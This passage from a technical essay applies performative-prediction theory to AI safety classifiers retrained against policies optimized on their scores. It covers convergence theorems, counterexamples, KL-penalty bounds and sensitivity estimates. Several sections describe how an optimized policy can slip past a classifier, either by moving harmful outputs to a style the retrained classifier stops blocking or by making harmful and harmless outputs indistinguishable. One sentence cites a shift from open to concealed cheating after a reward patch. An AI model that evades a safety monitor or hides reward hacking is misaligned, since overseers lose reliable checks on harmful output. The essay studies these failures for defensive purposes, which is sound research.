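If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is less than 1, so retraining brings any two classifiers closer together. Exactly one classifier is then stable, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

To see why, let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′). Strong convexity pulls a and b together. Since a minimizes the loss on D(θ), that loss must slope upward at b in the direction leading away from a:

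(b − a) · (slope at b of the loss on D(θ)) ≥ γ ‖b − a‖²

On D(θ′), however, b is the best classifier. The loss on D(θ′) therefore has no upward slope at b in this direction.

Sensitivity pushes a and b apart, but only to a limited extent. The two slopes at b differ only because the data differ. The data moved by an average of at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β, so

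γ ‖b − a‖² ≤ εβ ‖b − a‖ ‖θ − θ′‖

Dividing both sides by γ‖b − a‖ gives the result. The Banach fixed-point theorem completes the proof, since a map that shrinks all distances by at least some constant factor has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly leads to that point.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, seven rounds reduce the distance at least a hundredfold. If it is 0.9, up to 44 rounds may be necessary.

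A one-parameter example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, shows both sides of the threshold. A model predicts a single number θ, and after it is deployed the true outcome is 0.3 + εθ. Retraining with squared loss sets the next prediction to the outcome just observed, so θ is replaced by 0.3 + εθ.

| Round | θ when ε = 0.5 | θ when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.66 |
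| 3 | 0.525 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.581 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 7.79 |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions approach 0.6, which is stable because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. With ε = 1.2, the stable prediction is −1.5, but each round increases θ's distance from it by 20%. With ε = 1, no stable prediction exists, and θ rises by 0.3 each round.

### What happens when an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption. In every row of the table, y is the outcome after the deployment of θ.

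| Failed assumption | Loss | Outcome | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 | y = εθ | alternates between 1 and −1 |
| Joint smoothness | C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², with C large | y = εθ | alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
| ε below γ/β | (y − θ)² | y = 0.3 + 1.2θ | moves away without limit |
| Finite sensitivity | (y − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1 | y = 1 if θ < 1/2, otherwise 0 | alternates between 0 and 1 |

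In the strong-convexity example, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Any positive θ produces a positive outcome, and retraining on that outcome gives θ = −1. That value produces a negative outcome, and retraining then gives θ = 1. Retraining keeps alternating between these two values however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is stable. In general, a stable classifier exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the sensitivity is finite and the parameters have a bounded range, but retraining may never reach it.

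In the joint-smoothness example, the slope of the loss jumps where yθ = −1. With ε = 0.1, retraining alternates forever between θ = 2 and θ = −5.

In the finite-sensitivity example, a tiny change in the prediction θ around 1/2 reverses the outcome. A prediction of 0 makes the outcome 1, and a prediction of 1 makes it 0, so no prediction is stable. The best choice is 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2. Something similar could happen with a safety classifier that blocks one style of harmful response. Suppose the policy moves all its harmful content to a second style, and developers retrain the classifier only on the new outputs. The classifier may then stop blocking the first style, and the policy can return to it.

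The counterexamples prove that no weaker set of these assumptions guarantees convergence for every problem, but retraining may still converge in a particular problem that violates them.

For a smooth loss that is convex but not strongly convex, developers can restore convergence by adding a quadratic penalty. If ε is below 1 and the parameters have a bounded range, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier's performative risk is within O(√ε/(1 − ε)) of the minimum.

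### Strategic classification

Researchers most often study performative prediction through strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision. A bank publishes a rule for estimating default risk, and each loan applicant then chooses new features x′ to maximize

(benefit of x′ under the rule) − (cost of changing x to x′)

This behavior defines a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of applicants after they adapt to rule θ. Economists call this interaction a Stackelberg game because the bank moves first and the applicants respond. The bank's best strategy is the performatively optimal classifier.

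Perdomo and colleagues assume that applicants want to lower a linear risk score with weights θ, and that their costs grow with the square of the change. Each applicant then shifts the features they can control from x to x − εθ. If the score gives the number of open credit lines a weight of 0.4 and ε is 2, every applicant reduces this feature by 0.8 units. Two scores whose weights are a distance r apart move each applicant to points at most εr apart, so the sensitivity of the map is at most ε.

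Strategic classification changes the relationship between features and labels, even though each person's true label stays the same, so it is not covariate shift. For example, an applicant who closes a credit card to please the bank is no less likely to default, so people with few credit lines become riskier as a group than they used to be.

To test the theorem, the researchers simulated this game with records of 18,357 borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted. The simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. The bank used logistic regression, a standard linear method for estimating probabilities, with a penalty that made γ about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027.

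Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed to converge for large ones. The researchers also tested repeated gradient descent, which adjusts the classifier by one small step per round instead of fully refitting it. This also converged for small ε, although none of the values tested met the stricter condition they had proved for it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later proved that the exact threshold for gradient descent is also γ/β.

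Although the borrowers' records were real, their reactions were simulated. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to many different classifiers. Collecting one would be slow because applicants may take years to change their finances, and the data would cover only deployed classifiers.

### A stable classifier can still be a bad one

Retraining is useful only if the stable classifier also has a low performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues limit the distance d between any stable classifier θS and any optimal classifier θO:

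d ≤ 2Lzε/γ

where Lz is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in a data point. The proof compares the two classifiers on the data that θS brings about. By strong convexity, θO's loss on these data exceeds θS's by at least (γ/2)d². But θO has the lower performative risk, so its loss must be at least (γ/2)d² higher on D(θS) than on D(θO). Sensitivity limits this difference to Lzεd, so (γ/2)d² ≤ Lzεd.

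In some problems, the stable classifier is also the one with the lowest loss. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' example, an app predicts how long a drive will take, and longer predictions discourage drivers from using the route. Suppose the trip takes 20 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 12 minutes, and each minute the app predicts above 20 shortens the trip by half a minute. On rainy days the stable prediction is 28 minutes. The trip then takes exactly 28 minutes, so no other prediction could have a lower loss.

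But the bound can also be too loose to mean anything. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the stable classifier is the worst one possible. In a simple version, θ lies between −1 and 1, the data point after deployment is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Here γ and β are both 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 satisfies the convergence theorem. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 in each round and converges to 0. The performative risk, however, is

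PR(θ) = θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²

which is highest at 0. Starting from θ = 1, the risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then to −0.08, and finally to 0. Each retraining lowers the loss on the data just collected but increases the loss after the next deployment. The bound allows a distance of 1.5 between the stable and optimal classifiers, which tells us nothing, because no allowed θ is more than 1 away from the stable one.

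In another of their examples, predictions are self-fulfilling. The outcome is random, with an average equal to the model's prediction and a spread proportional to it. Every model is stable because the average matches its prediction, but the expected loss grows with the square of θ.

A safety classifier could be stable because the policy's outputs contain nothing that helps it tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Suppose that 10% of prompts ask for something harmful, and developers reward the policy for both helpfulness and a high classifier score. The classifier judges responses by features such as tone and level of detail. If it gives every response the same score, only helpfulness affects the policy's training, and the policy may learn to answer every request in the same polite, detailed style. Then 10% of its outputs are harmful, and they have the same features as the harmless ones.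 The best classifier for these outputs estimates a 10% probability of harm for every response. Since this is again a uniform score, the classifier is stable, and it is also perfectly calibrated. But if it blocks only responses with an estimated probability of harm above 50%, it accepts everything, so false acceptances make up 10% of all outputs and 100% of harmful outputs.

A different classifier might have a much lower error once the policy adapts to it. Suppose it estimates a high probability of harm for detailed responses and 1% for vague ones. It would do badly on the current outputs, since 90% of the detailed responses are harmless. But a policy trained against it would give less detail, and perhaps only 1% of its vague responses would be harmful. The average squared error would fall from 0.09 to about 0.01, though the responses would be less helpful. Retraining would not find this classifier,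 because each round of retraining uses only outputs from the current policy.

### Searching for the optimum directly

Miller and colleagues study when developers can minimize the performative risk itself, which is hard mainly because this risk can have several separate low points even if the loss has only one on any fixed dataset. They prove that the performative risk is convex, and so has no misleading low points, if ε is at most γ/(2β) and the distribution map satisfies mixture dominance. Under this condition, any weighted average of two classifiers brings about data no harder to predict than a mixture of the two classifiers' data with the same weights. The threshold for ε is half the one for retraining. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.75, ε lies between the two thresholds, so retraining converges but the performative risk is not convex.

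For some distribution maps, the performative risk is convex however strong the response is. This is true of a location family, in which the classifier shifts every data point by an amount proportional to θ, if the loss is also sufficiently curved in the data. The earlier example with outcome 0.3 + 1.2θ is a location family. Retraining moves away from the stable point, but developers could work out the line by deploying θ = 0 and observing 0.3, then deploying θ = 1 and observing 1.5. They could then solve for the prediction that matches its own outcome, −1.5, which has a loss of zero.

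The two-stage method of Miller and colleagues generalizes this calculation. In the first stage, developers deploy randomly chosen classifiers and use linear regression to estimate how the data respond. In the second, they use this estimate to simulate the data that would result from deploying any given classifier, and choose the classifier with the lowest simulated loss. With d parameters and a similar number of data dimensions, getting within Δ of the lowest risk takes on the order of d/Δ samples. Adjusting the classifier by trial and error instead, observing only its loss after each deployment, takes about d²/Δ². For d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples compared with 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

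In a simulated regression problem, methods that seek a stable point came close to the optimum when ε was 0.01 but made no progress when it was 100. The two-stage method worked about equally well at both values. In the credit simulation, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate with ε = 100 than with ε = 0.0001. The methods that seek a stable point stopped improving much after about 10,000 samples when ε was 100.

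Miller and colleagues also report that the two-stage method was clearly more accurate at ε = 0.0001, and take this as evidence that stable classifiers do worse even when the response is weak. The comparison is not convincing, because applicants barely change their features at that value, so the stable and optimal classifiers should be almost identical. The accuracy gap probably arose because the stability-seeking methods had not finished converging.

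The two-stage method is also very hard to use in practice, because its first stage deploys a new random classifier for every observation. For a safety classifier, each deployment would mean training another policy. If the real response does not have the assumed form, the estimate will also contain an error that more data cannot remove.

### How many labels and rounds retraining needs

Developers have limited labels. In the analysis by Perdomo and colleagues, retraining on finite samples still approaches the stable classifier if ε is below γ/(2β), but the required sample size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For the credit data, which have ten features and an outcome, reaching modest precision could require on the order of 10^11 labels per round, ignoring constants.

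Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by analyzing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the classifier after each labelled example. They compare two schedules for releasing the updated classifier. Greedy deployment releases it after every example, and its error bound falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments. Lazy deployment collects many examples between releases. Its error bound can fall as quickly as 1/k^α, for any chosen α, if the number of examples collected before the next release grows as k^(1.1α). With α = 2, doubling the number of deployments cuts the bound to a quarter, but the number of examples needed before the next release grows about 4.6 times.

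In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the data responded weakly to the classifier, and lazy deployment did better when the response was strong. Lazy deployment also makes more sense when each release requires a lot of resources, as it would if developers had to train a new policy every time.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the convergence rate of Perdomo and colleagues is the best possible for ordinary retraining. For any allowed values of the constants, there is a problem where the distance to the stable classifier shrinks no faster than (εβ/γ)^t over t rounds. The example with outcome 0.3 + 0.5θ behaves this way, since the distance between θ and 0.6 halves exactly in each round.

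The classifier can also be retrained on a combination of data from several earlier rounds. Under the same assumptions, no such combination can guarantee convergence faster than (εβ/2γ)^t. If εβ/γ is 0.8, ordinary retraining removes at least 20% of the remaining distance in each round, and the best combination could guarantee removing at most 60%.

### Gradual and history-dependent responses

The theory so far assumes that the data depend only on the latest classifier. People may instead adapt slowly, and developers may continue training from their current policy instead of starting again from π0. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj allow for this in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) by replacing the distribution map with a transition map:

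new distribution = Tr(old distribution; θ)

In one example, the population is divided into several equal groups, some of which respond to the newest classifier and others to older ones. In another, called geometric decay, a fixed share of the population adapts to the current classifier in each round and the rest stays the same.

A classifier and a distribution are then a stable pair if deploying the classifier leaves the distribution unchanged and the classifier is the best one for that distribution. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to such a pair under a condition similar to the limit on ε. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes a more general case, in which the data can depend in any way on all the classifiers deployed so far.

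Slow adaptation can delay convergence or make it possible. Suppose half the population adapts in each round. If the eventual outcome is 0.3 + 0.5θ, where θ is the current prediction, retraining replaces θ with 0.15 + 0.75θ. The prediction still converges to 0.6, but its distance from 0.6 shrinks by a quarter each round instead of by half. If the eventual outcome is 0.3 − 1.2θ, higher predictions lead to lower outcomes. With immediate adaptation, retraining overshoots by more each time, producing 0, 0.3, −0.06, 0.37, −0.15. With gradual adaptation, it replaces θ with 0.15 − 0.1θ and settles at 0.136 almost at once.

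Retraining on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds has a similar damping effect and also makes the 0.3 − 1.2θ example converge. It does not help with 0.3 + 1.2θ, where each round pushes the prediction further in the same direction.

### Neural networks

The original theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by stating their assumptions in terms of the model's predictions instead. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction even when the prediction comes from a neural network. Assuming that people respond to a model's predictions is also more realistic than assuming they respond to its parameters.

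In return, they need a stronger assumption about the data. Their version of sensitivity uses the chi-squared divergence, and requires that

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε × (average squared difference between the predictions of f and f′)

If the set of possible prediction functions is convex, retraining converges when

√(Cε) × M/γ < 1

where γ is now the strong convexity in the prediction, M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and C limits how much rarer any input can become after deployment. The functions that a neural network can represent usually do not form a convex set. For squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove that such a network converges to the neighborhood of a stable solution if √(Cε) × M/γ is below 1/2. The neighborhood is smaller if the network can approximate the best predictions more closely.

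A small Wasserstein sensitivity would not guarantee that retraining settles down. In one counterexample, all the inputs move to a single point whose position depends on the model's slope, and retraining replaces a slope s with 3.75/s. Starting from 1.5, the slope alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, however small the sensitivity is. Moving a single point slightly produces a small Wasserstein distance but an infinite chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared condition excludes this example because it requires every input possible under one model to be possible under the others.

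Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theory on credit data with a simulated response called resample-if-rejected. The bank rejects an applicant with probability f + δ, where f is the model's score and δ is a constant. A rejected applicant replaces the features they can control with those of a randomly chosen person. In this setting √(Cε) × M/γ equals (1 − δ)/δ, so the theorem for neural networks requires δ to be above about 0.67. A small neural network converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, and so did networks with more hidden units.

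Since δ is the lowest possible probability of rejection, the guarantee applies only if the bank rejects even its safest applicants at least two thirds of the time. The feedback is then very mild, because the model's predictions have little influence on who changes their features.

Khorsandi and colleagues weaken the conditions somewhat. They measure differences between predictions on the data that a deployed model produces, which removes C from the condition for a convex set of functions. The condition becomes √ε × M/γ < 1. If C is close to 1, retraining on the average of the last two rounds' data raises the limit from 1 to about 1.155. In a credit simulation with the same kind of response, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by each deployment, particularly in the early rounds. Each additional round helped less. These gains are modest, so the guarantees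 still apply only when the data respond weakly to the model's predictions.

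## Do policies optimized against a safety classifier meet those conditions?

Retraining is guaranteed to converge only if ε, the shift in the data per unit change in the classifier, is below γ/β. Whether a safety classifier meets this condition depends largely on how developers optimize the policy against it. A KL penalty limits how much a small change in the classifier's scores can affect the policy's outputs, whereas without the penalty even a tiny change can replace every output.

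### Policies trained with a KL penalty

The best policy under a KL penalty gives each output y a probability proportional to the weight π0(y) exp(s(y)/η). If retraining the classifier changes each output's score by at most Δ, it multiplies each weight by a factor between e^(−Δ/η) and e^(Δ/η).

Take any event, such as "the response contains working malware", with probability a before the change and b after it. At worst, the weight of these outputs grows by e^(Δ/η) and the weight of all others shrinks by the same factor, so

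b/(1 − b) ≤ e^(2Δ/η) × a/(1 − a)

The gap b − a is largest when a and b are equally far from 1/2, which gives b = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/η)) and a = 1 − b. Subtracting,

total variation ≤ tanh(Δ/(2η))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is small and never exceeds 1. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove the general form of this bound, tanh(H/4), where H is the range of the log-likelihood ratio, and show that some pairs of distributions reach it. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, derives the slightly looser bound Δ/(2η) for a closely related penalty that favors randomness.

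| Largest change in any score | η = 5 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.05 | Always the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | up to 100% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 76% | up to 100% |

The odds inequality is more useful than total variation for rare events. With η = 0.05 and Δ = 0.01, the odds of any event rise by a factor of at most e^0.4, or about 1.49. If 0.10% of the old policy's outputs belong to some harmful category, at most 0.15% of the new policy's outputs do.

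These bounds describe the exact optimum. By Pinsker's inequality, a run that stops short of it by a KL divergence of 0.2, as in the earlier example with η = 0.05, can differ from it by up to 32% in total variation. Two runs against the same classifier could differ by as much as 63%. This difference does not shrink as the classifiers become more alike, so no finite sensitivity constant can account for it. At best, the loop settles into a neighborhood of a stable point.

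### Policies that choose the top score

Suppose a policy always picks the higher-scoring of two possible responses, which score 0.90 and 0.91. If retraining raises the lower score by 0.02, the policy switches completely to the other response. A KL-penalized policy with η = 0.05, where both responses are equally likely under π0, gives the response that first scored 0.91 a probability of 55% before retraining and 45% after.

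Xu proves that when several outputs tie for the top score, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make one of them the only best choice. Choosing at random among the tied outputs does not prevent a large shift, because a policy that divides its probability evenly among ten of them would still move 90% of it to the new best output. The policy is insensitive only where the best output leads by more than 2Δ, but a language model usually has many nearly equivalent ways to phrase an answer.

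Xu uses these results to explain abrupt changes in trained models' behavior, such as a shift from open to concealed cheating after developers patch a reward. This explanation is plausible, but others are possible, and the theorems concern policies that optimize perfectly.

Best-of-n selection has the same weakness. If all of π0's responses to a prompt score between 0.90 and 0.91, changing each score by at most 0.01 can reverse their order. Best-of-100 would then release responses from the opposite end of the original ranking. The likelihood ratio is at most 100, which limits how far each selected distribution can be from π0, but the distributions before and after the score change can still barely overlap.

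In strategic classification, applicants who respond perfectly to a published rule resemble a policy that always takes the top score. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves that stable classifiers no longer exist in that model once some randomly chosen share of the population does not respond. It recommends modelling people's responses as noisy, which makes the population's behavior change more smoothly. A KL penalty has the same effect on a policy.

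### A worked example

We calculate how strong the KL penalty must be for a simple safety classifier. This calculation is our own, not a published result. The classifier is a logistic regression on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt and its response. The embeddings have norm at most 1 and the parameters have norm at most 2. Developers add a ridge penalty of (0.1/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, and the policy's reward is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is acceptable.

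Moving a share of probability equal to the total variation across the whole data space gives the largest possible Wasserstein distance. The sensitivity is therefore at most

ε = (diameter of the data space) × K/(2η)

where K is the most that a score can change per unit change in θ.

| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.25 | the logistic curve's slope is at most 1/4, and embeddings have norm at most 1 |
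| diameter | √5 = 2.24 | embeddings are at most 2 apart and labels at most 1 apart |
| ε | 0.28/η | 2.24 × 0.25/(2η) |
| β | √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.80 | a unit move of the embedding changes the loss's slope by at most 1.5, and a unit move of the label by at most 1 |
| γ | 0.1 | the ridge penalty |

The condition εβ/γ < 1 becomes 5.04/η < 1, so η must exceed 5.04. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so training can then make no output more than e^(1/5.04) = 1.22 times as probable. A false-acceptance rate of 0.10% of all outputs could rise to no more than 0.12%. But training could also reduce the probability of a harmful response by at most 18%, so it would hardly improve the policy's safety. The KL divergence from π0 would be at most 0.005, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2 selection.

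Developers could keep η at 0.05 by raising the ridge weight to just above 10. The trained parameters would then have a norm of at most 0.05, and every score would lie between 0.487 and 0.513. The classifier would be stable but would barely distinguish harmful responses from acceptable ones.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes the worst case at every step. We can relax it by leaving out the Wasserstein distance. The gradient of the logistic loss has norm at most 0.88 at any data point, so the average gradient changes by at most 1.76 times the total variation. The requirement then falls to η > 2.2. Since these scores range only from 0.12 to 0.88, training could make an output at most 41% more probable, which is still very mild optimization.

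In some problems, retraining may converge at any η. For example, suppose every acceptable output has the one-dimensional embedding 1 and every harmful output has −1. The loss is then the same function of θ for both, so the same classifier is best for any mixture of them. Retraining finds it in one round, however strongly developers optimize the policy.

### Neural networks

Most safety classifiers are neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. In this setting, theorists usually look for a stationary stable solution, a classifier whose loss has a near-zero gradient on the data that its own deployment produces. Li and Wai (2024) prove in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* that gradient-based retraining approaches such a solution, with a remaining error proportional to the sensitivity ε and to the noise in the gradients. Taking several training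 steps between deployments reduces this error. Xie (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, removes the dependence on noise and leaves an error of order ε² + ε⁴.

This error is small only if ε is well below 1. In the logistic example with η = 0.05, ε is 5.6 and ε² + ε⁴ is about 1,000, ignoring constants. A stationary classifier also may not be the best one even for its own data, since the slope can be zero at a poor solution.

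The conditions that Mofakhami and colleagues use for networks give a stronger conclusion but are hard to meet with optimized policies. Their ε is the largest ratio, over pairs of classifiers, of the chi-squared divergence between the two deployed distributions to the average squared difference between the classifiers' predictions on the original data. Suppose one classifier gives every output a score of 0, and a second differs only in giving a score of 1 to an output with a one-in-a-million probability under π0. The average squared difference is then 0.000001. At η = 0.1, training against the second classifier makes the rare output about 21,550 times as probable, and the chi-squared divergence is about 464, so ε is at least 460 million.

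With squared error, the guarantee for networks requires √ε to be below a threshold of at most 1/2, but here √ε exceeds 21,000. The average difference between two classifiers' predictions can be small even when they disagree completely on a rare output, and optimization can make that output much more probable. If such outputs can be arbitrarily rare, the same calculation shows that the guarantee never applies when training can make an output more than 50% more probable.

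### Pass-or-fail decisions

The theorems also require a smooth training loss, but the false-acceptance rate uses a zero-one loss, which jumps when a score crosses the threshold. A classifier can therefore be stable for the logistic loss while another classifier makes fewer false acceptances on the same outputs.

A small change in the classifier can also cause a large change in the policy if developers reward the policy for the classifier's verdict instead of its score. Suppose π0 gives one response to a prompt 0.1% of the time, and the classifier blocks every response to that prompt. Retraining the classifier then raises this response's score from 0.499 to 0.501, just past the threshold. With a reward of 1 for passing and η = 0.1, the response's share of the policy's outputs jumps from 0.1% to 96%. If the reward were the score, and no other score changed by more than 0.002, retraining would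 move at most 1% of the policy's probability.

Little existing theory covers this case. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, point out that a threshold can violate the sensitivity condition and that researchers have not studied this widely. Mofakhami and colleagues leave responses to decisions, rather than to predictions, for future work.

### Policies that start from their previous version

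The tanh bound assumes that each KL penalty refers to π0. Developers who continue from the current policy may instead measure the penalty from that policy. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after T rounds is

π_T(y) ∝ π0(y) exp((s_1(y) + … + s_T(y))/η)

where s_t is the classifier's score in round t. The effects of the rounds add up. If the scores stay the same, a hundred rounds at η = 5 move the policy exactly as far as one round at η = 0.05. A penalty strong enough for a single round therefore does not keep the whole loop within the condition.

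Such a loop can reach a fixed point only if all the outputs the policy produces have the same score, because otherwise another round of training would change the policy. The starting policy also has a lasting effect. If developers train two different policies against the same series of classifiers, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for any given output stays the same, apart from normalization.

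The starting point also matters in experiments. Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of starting each round of training on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Restarting from the base policy was robust but limited how far the policy could be optimized. Policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models improved, although the gains became smaller.

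### When only accepted cases have labels

Retraining can also fail when developers see labels only for the cases they accept. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can lead as far from the right classifier as the parameter range allows, even if the classifier doesn't influence the population.

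In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. The model's score is θx, with θ between 0 and some limit B, and the bank accepts applicants with scores of at least 0. If the bank had labels for every applicant, the best model would have θ = 0, because any larger value wrongly lowers the score of the majority. But once the bank uses a positive θ, it accepts only applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay. Retraining on them pushes θ up to B.

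The researchers' remedy is to include the rejected cases with a worst-case loss, based on an interval that contains each case's probability of a positive label. For logistic regression on features of norm at most 1, one such update differs from the fully labelled update by at most

κ = (1/γ) × (average over all cases of the interval's width, counting accepted cases as 0)

If ordinary retraining shrinks distances by a factor c per round, the robust version eventually stays within κ/(1 − c) of the stable classifier. Suppose a classifier blocks 2.9% of outputs, γ is 0.1 and c is 0.5. If developers know nothing about the blocked outputs, each interval has width 1 and κ/(1 − c) is 0.58. Intervals of width 0.1 would reduce it to 0.058.

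Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The initial credit scores came from real data. After each deployment, scores rose for applicants who were likely to repay and fell for the others, and the change was larger when the model predicted a higher chance of repayment. The robust method ended at an average distance of 0.212 from the classifier that full labels would have produced, closer than any competing method did. Adding data from earlier rounds barely improved training on accepted cases alone, and an estimator that reweighted the accepted cases diverged.

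Safety developers are in a better position than a bank, because annotators can read and label a blocked response. But blocked responses still go unlabelled if developers label only the responses that users see or report, or if a label depends on what happens after someone acts on a response. Developers can avoid the first case by labelling a random sample of blocked responses in every round.

### Estimating the sensitivity

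The worked example had a known sensitivity because the policy was an exact optimum. For a real policy, developers would have to measure it. They can train one policy against each of two classifiers, draw outputs from the second policy, π2, and calculate

total variation = average of max(0, 1 − π1(y | x)/π2(y | x))

This requires no labels, but two runs against the same classifier may produce different policies, so developers need repeated runs to separate the classifier's effect from training noise. The theorem requires a limit that holds for every pair of classifiers, so testing a few pairs can show that the sensitivity is too large but not that it is small enough.

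*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) instead defines sensitivity by how much prediction errors differ between two deployed distributions. This is closer to what safety developers want to know, but measuring it would require labels.

If the response has a simple form, developers can work out its strength from a few rounds of retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes whose average is a fixed part plus b times the deployed prediction. In the earlier example with outcome 0.3 + 1.2θ, the first two rounds change the prediction by 0.30 and 0.36, and dividing the second change by the first gives b = 1.2. Developers can then calculate the stable prediction without deploying specially chosen classifiers. The method fails if the population also drifts for other reasons, because the ratio then reflects both effects.

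A simpler goal is to find out whether a classifier influences its data at all. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this called CheckerBoard. It divides the range of a feature into regions and assigns each region a fixed prediction, whatever the true label. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions. If predictions influence the data, a class should grow or shrink differently when its members receive correct predictions than when they receive wrong ones, and a statistical test checks for this difference.

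In simulations with 100,000 cases per run, where correct predictions made similar cases rarer, the test detected strong feedback in all 50 runs, feedback a tenth as strong in half the runs, and feedback a hundredth as strong in 4%. With no feedback, it raised a false alarm in 10% of runs. Across all experiments, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but two tests at the 1% level should raise false alarms in only about 2% of runs.

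The test failed at every strength of feedback on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent, and a safety classifier's false acceptances may be rarer than that. It also worked less well when an ordinary classifier handled some of the cases, because the data soon settled into a stable state, so the test has to run early. The test also requires deliberate mistakes, which would be unacceptable if harmful responses reached users, but developers could make them in a separate training run. All of these experiments used simulated feedback, including those on real datasets.

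### Retraining where the theorem is silent

Retraining can work well without a guarantee that it will converge. Valdrighi and colleagues could not prove that their robust method converges, but in their simulations each new deployment eventually raised the loss by less than 0.0001.

Hardt gives a theoretical reason for optimism. He allows deployment to change arbitrarily how often each input appears, provided that no input becomes impossible. If the classifier can fit the correct prediction for each input separately, the best classifier changes only if the outcome for a given input changes. Whether a response is harmful does not depend on the classifier, so retraining with unlimited labels would reach a stable classifier in one round.

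Real classifiers fall short of this ideal because they have limited capacity and labels. At η = 0.05, training can make an output that scores 0 about 500 million times rarer relative to one that scores 1. New samples would then not include it, and a retrained classifier could stop blocking it, as in the earlier example of two harmful styles. Keeping labelled outputs from earlier rounds is an obvious remedy, but it has limited support from worst-case theory. The guarantee proved by Khorsandi and colleagues is strongest when two rounds of data are combined, and it is weaker with more than five rounds than with one.

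Hardt also proves that retraining can converge when outcomes respond strongly to predictions, if part of the outcome does not depend on the model and developers penalize large predictions enough. With a penalty weight of δ, each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by b/(1 + δ). For b = 3 and δ = 6, the factor is 3/7. The resulting predictions rank cases correctly but have the wrong scale. This may be acceptable for recommending videos, but it would change which outputs a safety classifier with a fixed threshold accepts.

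He analyzes language models trained repeatedly on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If a share λ of the mixture is generated, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by λ. With 10% real text, 22 rounds remove 90% of the distance. If developers instead keep all earlier text and include 10% real text in each new batch, the distance after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−0.1), so removing 90% would take on the order of 10 billion rounds. These figures are calculations for ideal models with unlimited data, not experimental results.

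They also assume that each model reproduces its training data without favoring any of it. When a classifier selects the generated text, a small share of real text may not be enough. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites work by Wei and Zhang showing that noisy or manipulated selection can systematically pull this kind of retraining loop away from what users want.

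Errors can build up over repeated rounds of training on text selected by a classifier. Suppose one response in 10,000 is a false acceptance, and the classifier scores it above all others. In each round, developers train the next model on 10% real text, which has the original error rate, and 90% text chosen by best-of-4 selection. While false acceptances are rare, selection multiplies their share by about 4, and mixing in real text reduces that factor to about 3.6. Their share grows from 0.01% to 6% in five rounds and 86% in eight. With best-of-4 selection, more than three quarters of the training text would have to be real to prevent this growth.

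## Can a guarantee be restored by recalibrating as the outputs shift?

Developers can restore a guarantee by labelling outputs of the optimized policy and setting a new threshold, even if no theorem shows that retraining will converge. But the new threshold may change the policy again. One published method lowers the threshold in small steps and leaves a margin for the resulting changes in the policy. Another retrains until the classifier is nearly stable, then calibrates it.

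### Conformal calibration

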